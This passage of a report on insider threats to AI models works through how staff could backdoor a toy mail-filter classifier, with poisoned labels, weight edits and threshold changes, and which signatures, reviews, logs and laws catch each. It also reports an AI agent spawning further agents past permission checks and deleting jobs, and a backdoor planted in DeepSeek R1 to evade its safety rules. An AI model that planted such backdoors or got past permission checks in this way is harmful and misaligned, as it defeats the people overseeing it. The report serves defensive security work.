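A complete list would be longer and would include swapping the weights file, which particularly concerns Banerjee and Aarne. They consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority because these are relatively easy to detect, but their examples are crude changes that damage performance. The hand-edited backdoors of Hong and colleagues did little damage, so the provider shouldn't drop direct changes from the list on the assumption that they are easy to detect.

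### Ranking paths when there are few incidents

The usual way to rank attack paths is to multiply how often each one is likely to succeed by the harm each success does. Suppose the provider estimates that outside probing gets 5 to 100 malicious files a year past the filter, at a cost of $10,000 each, for yearly losses of $50,000 to $1 million. It also estimates that an insider plants a backdoor between once a decade and once in a thousand years, at a cost of $5 million each time, for average yearly losses of $5,000 to $500,000. Probing probably ranks higher, but the ranges overlap so much that the true order could be the reverse.

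Scores from 1 to 5 hide this problem. If the team gives probing a 5 for likelihood and a 2 for harm, and the backdoor a 1 and a 5, the products are 10 and 5. These numbers look precise, but nobody can tell from them that the backdoor's likelihood score of 1 stands for a range whose highest value is a hundred times its lowest.

The provider's own clean record may be weak evidence too, just like the lack of public cases. If the provider has seen no backdoor in T years and would notice each one with probability d, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

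3/(d·T)

per year. After ten years in which it would have noticed every backdoor, the limit is 0.3 a year. If it would notice only one in 20, the limit is six a year. Ranking by past incidents therefore favours attacks that leave traces, which for the mail filter means putting outside probing above nearly everything an insider might do.

Even the number of known cases depends on the definition. Reese and colleagues reported no hidden triggers in the wild, while Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening. Their example is a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories in 2025. They say this gave the language model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor that let users get around its safety rules. A provider learns little about dishonest employees from either statement.

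When the provider can't estimate how often an attack happens, it can still estimate how much work it takes and what the attacker gains. Evtimov and colleagues recommend comparing the two and trying to make attacks take more work than they are worth. The provider can measure the work by paying testers to attempt each path. The results go out of date because attackers adapt and controls change which path takes the least work.

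#### Recording uncertainty

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) sets standards for recording doubts. It is written for companies that build the most advanced AI models, but much of it suits a mail provider. Under its standards, reports should state uncertainty openly, put bounds on it where possible and present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. They should also explain what they leave out, because otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap.

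ATLAS can help with describing the evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a field that grades techniques by the evidence for their use. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An entry for the dishonest contractor might read:

- **Estimate:** between once in ten years and once in a thousand, at a cost of up to $5 million.
- **Evidence:** researchers have planted backdoors this way, but there is no public case of an insider doing so in a deployed classifier.
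- **Best argument that the estimate is too high:** contractors get files at random, so honest labels should outweigh dishonest ones.
- **Best argument that it is too low:** nobody has checked whether contractors can swap files with each other.
- **What would change it:** a test in which a trusted employee tries to plant a harmless trigger.

The last two lines also help the provider decide what to do next. An attack path with a wide range of estimated risk may deserve attention before one with a higher but well-understood risk, if the first is easy to test.

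### Controls, owners and evidence about insiders

Each path then gets at least one control and one named owner with the authority to fix the control if it fails. The owner shouldn't be the person the control is meant to restrain. If the head of administration owns the control on threshold changes, that person can make a change and then decide it needs no investigation. For paths that involve an executive, the owner needs a way to report to the board or an outside auditor.

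The provider needs evidence to judge whether the controls on insiders are good enough. Delaney and colleagues organise this evidence by means, motive and opportunity. They use "means" largely to refer to how much more a company's internal AI model would help an employee do serious harm, such as developing a weapon, than models anyone can use. A mail filter offers no such help, so the provider could instead ask who has the skill to edit weights or alter training code.

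Evidence on motive includes background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules, intentional or not, and how the company handles worrying behaviour. Where the law allows, it also includes the number of people the company has flagged. Delaney and colleagues caution that even excellent vetting can't eliminate the risk, particularly from foreign agents.

Their list for opportunity is the longest and the most useful to the mail provider:

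- the rules for who gets each kind of access, and roughly how many employees and contractors have it
- whether the company logs all use of the model and searches the logs for unusual patterns
- what prevents unauthorised use or changes, including approval by several people for sensitive operations
- training against manipulation and coercion, and a confidential way to report them
- penetration tests in which the testers play insiders, some of them with help from a foreign intelligence service
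- past security breaches and what the company did about them

Access counts are cheap to collect and hard to dispute. If the number of people who can replace the weights grows from four to 15 in a year, that is a warning sign even if nothing has gone wrong. The penetration tests cost more, but they can show whether a control works in practice. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which even Anthropic, a leading AI company, says that defending against sophisticated insiders requires more security investment than it has achieved so far.

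All this information would also help a dishonest employee, so Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the section on insiders as a separate, confidential annex. The mail provider could let all its engineers read the outside paths but restrict the details of the inside ones to the people who are responsible for the controls.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies provide an update within 14 days if a change undermines the case that a model is safe to use internally, and a report every three months in any case. They don't think a minor change, such as an edited system prompt, should by itself bring an already assessed system back into scope. That may be sensible for reports to a regulator, but the mail provider shouldn't apply it to its own threat model, because an edited prompt was enough to change Grok's answers, and one new threshold can switch off the filter for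 a sender.

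## Which IT security controls stop an insider from changing a model?

No single control protects a model from the people who build and run it. Each control covers one point between the data store and the mail servers and misses changes made elsewhere. The mail provider therefore needs a control at every step of its weekly update and needs to know what each one misses.

### Data and labels

Least privilege means giving people only the access their work requires, and only while they need it. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends a strict version in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and staff ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Suppose 15 employees of the mail provider can write to the training data at any time, for a total of 15 × 168 = 2,520 person-hours of access a week. If they instead request two-hour slots, and need six slots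 between them in a normal week, the total falls to 12 hours. A stolen password would then usually give no access, but an engineer with a valid reason for access could still misuse a two-hour slot.

People may also have more access than their employer thinks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to AI models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, after the flaw had been open for several weeks. The flaw let the contractors use the models but not change them.

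Once a file is in the training store, nobody should be able to alter or delete it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, copies in separate places and a log of every filter or transformation that staff apply. The provider saves corrections as new versions, so the old label stays visible, and records the exact version each training run used. This stops someone from secretly editing stored labels. But if a contractor mislabels a file on arrival, write-once storage preserves the wrong label. It can also conflict with customers' rights to have their data deleted. The provider can resolve this conflict by encrypting each file with a separate key and destroying the key on request.

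The store should also record where each file came from, who labelled it and, for machine-generated data, which model produced it. Banerjee and Aarne stress the last item because of subliminal learning, in which a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait, if both models derive from the same base model. A reviewer of the data will find nothing wrong, but the record lets the developer find and remove everything that came from the compromised model.

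#### A second opinion on labels

Suppose the provider sends every file to two contractors, chosen at random from 20, and an employee settles any disagreement. One dishonest contractor can then get a false label through only if the employee also makes a mistake. Two contractors who work together would both receive a given file only once in 190 times on average, because 20 people form 190 pairs. To mislabel the five files that can backdoor the toy filter, they would need about 950 files with the trigger. The other 945 would be labeled "malicious", which would cancel the effect of the five false labels.

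Double labelling doubles the cost of labelling, and it can't stop an insider who adds the trigger to harmless files and labels them correctly. Against that attack, the provider has to look for odd features that occur in only one class and limit who can add files. Random spot checks are unlikely to help. Anthropic spot-checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data for a different purpose, to see whether the data fitted the principles it sets for its models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely.

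An insider may also sabotage the program that screens new training files. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing the program by planting known bad samples. Suppose it normally catches 95% of such samples. A separate team plants 20 each week and raises an alarm if the program catches fewer than 17. An intact program would cause a false alarm less than once a year on average. If an insider had cut its detection rate to 50%, it would have about a 0.13% chance of passing each weekly test. The team has to remove the samples before training and keep them secret from the people who run the program. The program would still pass if an insider made it ignore only one particular trigger.

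### Code and training

Review by a second engineer is the main control against the altered loss calculations and fixed trigger detectors described earlier. This review has to cover the wrapper code, labelling scripts and build tools as well as the model. A person also has to review any changes that an AI agent writes.

Code review does not stop an engineer who can log in to the training machine and edit the program there. An isolated build does. The training run starts automatically from reviewed code and a fixed version of the data, on a machine that has no internet connection and that nobody can log in to. When training ends, the build service immediately records and signs the result, so an insider has no time to edit the weights before the provider takes their checksum.

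### What a hash and a signature prove

A SHA-256 hash, a common type of file fingerprint, has 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Finding a second file with a given hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

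The build service signs the hash of the weights file with a secret key, because an administrator who can replace the file can often replace an unsigned hash too. Each mail server then calculates the file's hash and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it.

A valid signature shows only that a file came from the build service. If an administrator adds a trigger weight of −10 to the finished filter on Friday, the hash changes and the servers reject the file. But if the filter learned the trigger from five mislabelled files during Thursday's training run, the build service signs the poisoned filter and every server accepts it.

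| What the insider does | What the signature check reveals | What has to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the weights after signing | A mismatch | The check itself |
| Edits the weights between training and signing | Nothing | An isolated build that signs its own output |
| Labels malware with the trigger "harmless" | Nothing | Random assignment and a second label |
| Changes the loss calculation or architecture | Nothing | Code review |
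| Tampers with the compiler before the provider signs the compiled filter | Nothing | A second build on separate machines |
| Reinstalls last year's filter | Nothing, because its signature is still valid | A version number or expiry date in the signed record |
| Raises the threshold | Nothing, if the signature covers only the weights | Approval of settings by a second person |

The provider can easily fix the last two problems by signing one record that contains the version number, an expiry date and the hashes of the weights, wrapper code, threshold and allow-list. Servers then refuse an expired filter or an unapproved setting. Administrators still need to change settings between weekly releases, so each change requires a new signed record and a second person's approval.

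### Release and live service

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release and that an independent check confirm the deployed model is the one they approved. A log should record who approved the release, which tests they relied on and how the model should behave. Approvers can't see a backdoor in the weights, but they can check that two people labelled the new files, that every code change had a reviewer and that the planted samples gave the expected result. Approval based only on the weekly accuracy figure adds almost no protection.

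The servers should also check the model after loading it. A server's report on its own file proves little, because an administrator who controls the server may be able to make it return the expected hash. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally use a hardware-enforced channel.

The mail provider could also check the filter's answers by saving 1,000 scores a day and recomputing them from the signed file on a separate machine. If somebody had swapped in a retrained network, many scores would differ slightly. But the toy filter with the extra weight of −10 would pass this check, because it gives ordinary files exactly the same scores as the original.

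Large language models need similar checks. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company started signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has caught one very rare, harmless fault.

### Logs and departing staff

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can rewrite an old entry without leaving a trace. One method links the entries by their hashes:

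hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. If an administrator changes entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator with full control could recalculate them all, so the provider should copy the latest hash every few minutes to a system that other people run.

This protects only recorded events. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's controls on misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological requests were off for roughly 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the log showed no problem. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The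 mail provider could guard against such a gap by sending itself an hourly test file that the filter should block, and raising an alarm if no block appears in the log.

In another case from the same report, an employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because no record exists. According to ai.rud.is, controls now in place would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover all staff and all use.

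When an employee leaves, the provider should close their account, cancel their access keys and approval rights, and change any shared passwords they knew. Contractors are easy to forget because their employer may not report that they have left. Closing an account doesn't undo changes already made, and Davis Lu built his kill switch to activate when his employer closed his account. The provider should therefore review what a departing engineer changed in recent months, preferably before closing the account. If it recorded who labelled each file, it can also relabel a suspect contractor's files and retrain the model.

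### What is in use and what is still research

Companies can already buy or build most of these controls. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), defines levels for recording how a build service produced a file. At the first level, a record exists. At the second, the build service signs it. The third also requires the service to keep builds separate from each other and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps. A separate set of levels covers source code, and the highest requires review by two people.

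OpenSSF's model-signing project signs a list of the hashes of all the files in a machine-learning model, so a user can detect if someone has changed, added or removed one. The first stable version came out in April 2025, and Nvidia has used it to sign models in its public catalogue.

Neither SLSA nor model signing checks whether the training data were good. A provenance record for the poisoned mail filter would correctly list the data, code and build service. It would mainly be useful later, if an analyst found a poisoned file and needed to know which releases had been trained on it.

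#### Repeating a training run

Reproducible training would allow a stronger check. A second team could repeat the run on separate machines with the recorded data, code and random numbers, then compare the hashes of the two sets of weights. If the hashes match, the original weights came from the recorded inputs, and nobody edited them along the way.

Retraining a model and comparing hashes is feasible for the toy mail filter but hard for a large network. Processors add numbers in an order that varies between runs, so rounding produces slightly different weights, and the hashes differ even when nobody has tampered with the training. Banerjee and Aarne list deterministic training as a subject for further research. They also point out that a hash check can't protect a training run in progress, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed value to compare them with.

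Saving the weights after every training step would let an auditor repeat a few parts of the run instead of all of it. If an insider tampered with one of 100 parts and the auditor repeats ten at random, the chance of finding it is 10%. For a mail filter with a million weights of four bytes each, saving 10,000 steps would take only 40 gigabytes. For a model with 5 trillion weights of two bytes each, a single copy takes 10 terabytes, and 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes.

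Reproducible training doesn't detect poisoned data. If the five mislabelled files are in the recorded training set, the second team's model has the same backdoor and the same hash.

### Collusion, administrators and executives

Most of these controls assume that two people won't work together. Suppose each of 30 employees can approve a change to the mail filter, and there is a 1% chance that any one of them would help a dishonest colleague. If software picks the approver at random, the attacker has a 1% chance of success. If the attacker can choose, the chance that at least one of the other 29 would help is

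1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 25%.

The attacker still has to find a colleague willing to approve the change, and asking the wrong one could expose the plan. Choosing approvers at random removes most of the attacker's advantage and takes almost no extra work. The provider can also require approvers from different teams, who are less likely to know each other or to share a grievance.

A careless reviewer can do as much damage as a dishonest one. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests for each bad one may stop reading them, so the provider should ask for a second approval only where it matters.

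Administrators are a harder problem because they often run the software that enforces the approval rule. An administrator who can switch the rule off can change the threshold alone and then switch the rule back on. The people who manage the servers should therefore not control the signing keys, the approval software or the copy of the log. Changing the approval rule should also require two approvals. Emergencies need an exception, because the second approver may be unavailable during a mail outage. The provider can let one administrator act alone if the system immediately alerts several others and the change expires after, say, four hours.

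Executives can pressure both approvers or appoint people who will agree. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive. The mail provider could let an executive give one of the two approvals but not waive the other. The board would have to control changes to that rule, and staff would need a way to report pressure to someone outside the executive's chain of command. These measures make an override slower and more visible, but probably can't stop an executive who has the board's support.

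#### The cost in time

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the measures they recommend slow people down so much that companies don't adopt them. If the mail provider makes 40 changes to its settings each day and a second person spends five minutes reviewing each, the reviews take over three hours a day. The delays may be a bigger problem than the reviewing time, especially when a customer is waiting for the filter to release an important file.

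Banerjee and Aarne suggest having different teams work on different stages of the data filters, so that no ordinary insider understands every stage. They acknowledge that this may produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who know the whole system.

Isolation is one of the most disruptive controls. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could feasibly isolate its networks within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and run typical workloads in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on equally strong physical security for these environments. It planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

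### What Anthropic says about its own defences

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* says the company can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders and places them outside the scope of ASL-3, the set of protections the company applies to its more capable models. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have permanent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, at the mail provider it would cover nearly everybody in a position to edit the weights, including an inexperienced engineer who is allowed to request two hours of access to the weights store.

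An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, made the same exclusion. It committed the company to strong controls on basic insider risk but left out sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

The report lists ten controls, including approval by a second employee, approved software and devices, hardware login keys, hourly logins for privileged accounts and central monitoring. These could make both tampering and theft harder. But the stated goal of ASL-3 security is to prevent theft of the weights, and some controls serve only that goal. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows the copying of several terabytes of weights out of the company but doesn't hinder an insider who changes them in place.

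Little had changed by August. According to ai.rud.is, the company's second risk report again excludes sophisticated insiders and says that no developer of the most advanced models, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard needed to stop them. The public version also omits caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well approval by a second person works in practice.

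By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI models. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements, which cover attempts to tamper with training as well as with weights. The company sets and assesses these targets itself.

### What laws and standards require

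Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both query-only attackers and insiders. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. An employee with valid access is arguably not an unauthorised third party, but the duty to deal with poisoning applies regardless of who does it. The article doesn't set a minimum number of approvers or mention signatures.

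These duties don't apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary malware filter probably falls into neither group, so the mail provider may never have to comply with Article 15.

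The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Delaney and colleagues point to a code of practice that requires its signatories to protect the most capable of these models against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The European standards body ETSI has a broader standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. These include keeping an audit trail and publishing hashes of model components that a developer shares with others. The standard is voluntary, but the mail provider could require it in contracts with suppliers.

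The US agency NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already includes least privilege, separation of duties, change control, integrity checks, log protection and removal of access when staff leave. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies and guidance for most private companies. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that explain how to apply such controls to AI. One covers organisations that use and fine-tune predictive models, and would suit the mail filter well.

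#### State laws on the largest models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most advanced models. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws' texts as substantially identical. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. The plan must also explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. However, the laws set no minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply with weak controls if it describes them accurately. California also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, which might help against an executive who overrides the controls.

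Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised changes to weights count as such an incident only if they lead to death or injury, so a backdoor that a company finds before it hurts anyone may not qualify. In its proposal for a national law, Anthropic (2026) would count any deliberate, malicious and unauthorised change to the weights. That definition might still not cover a poisoned training set, because the insider changes only the data and an authorised training run then changes the weights.

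Criminal law is similarly uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main US computer crime law applies to employees who subvert a model using access they were entitled to. A contractor who labels five malware files "harmless" also acts less obviously than Lu did, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the mislabeling was deliberate.
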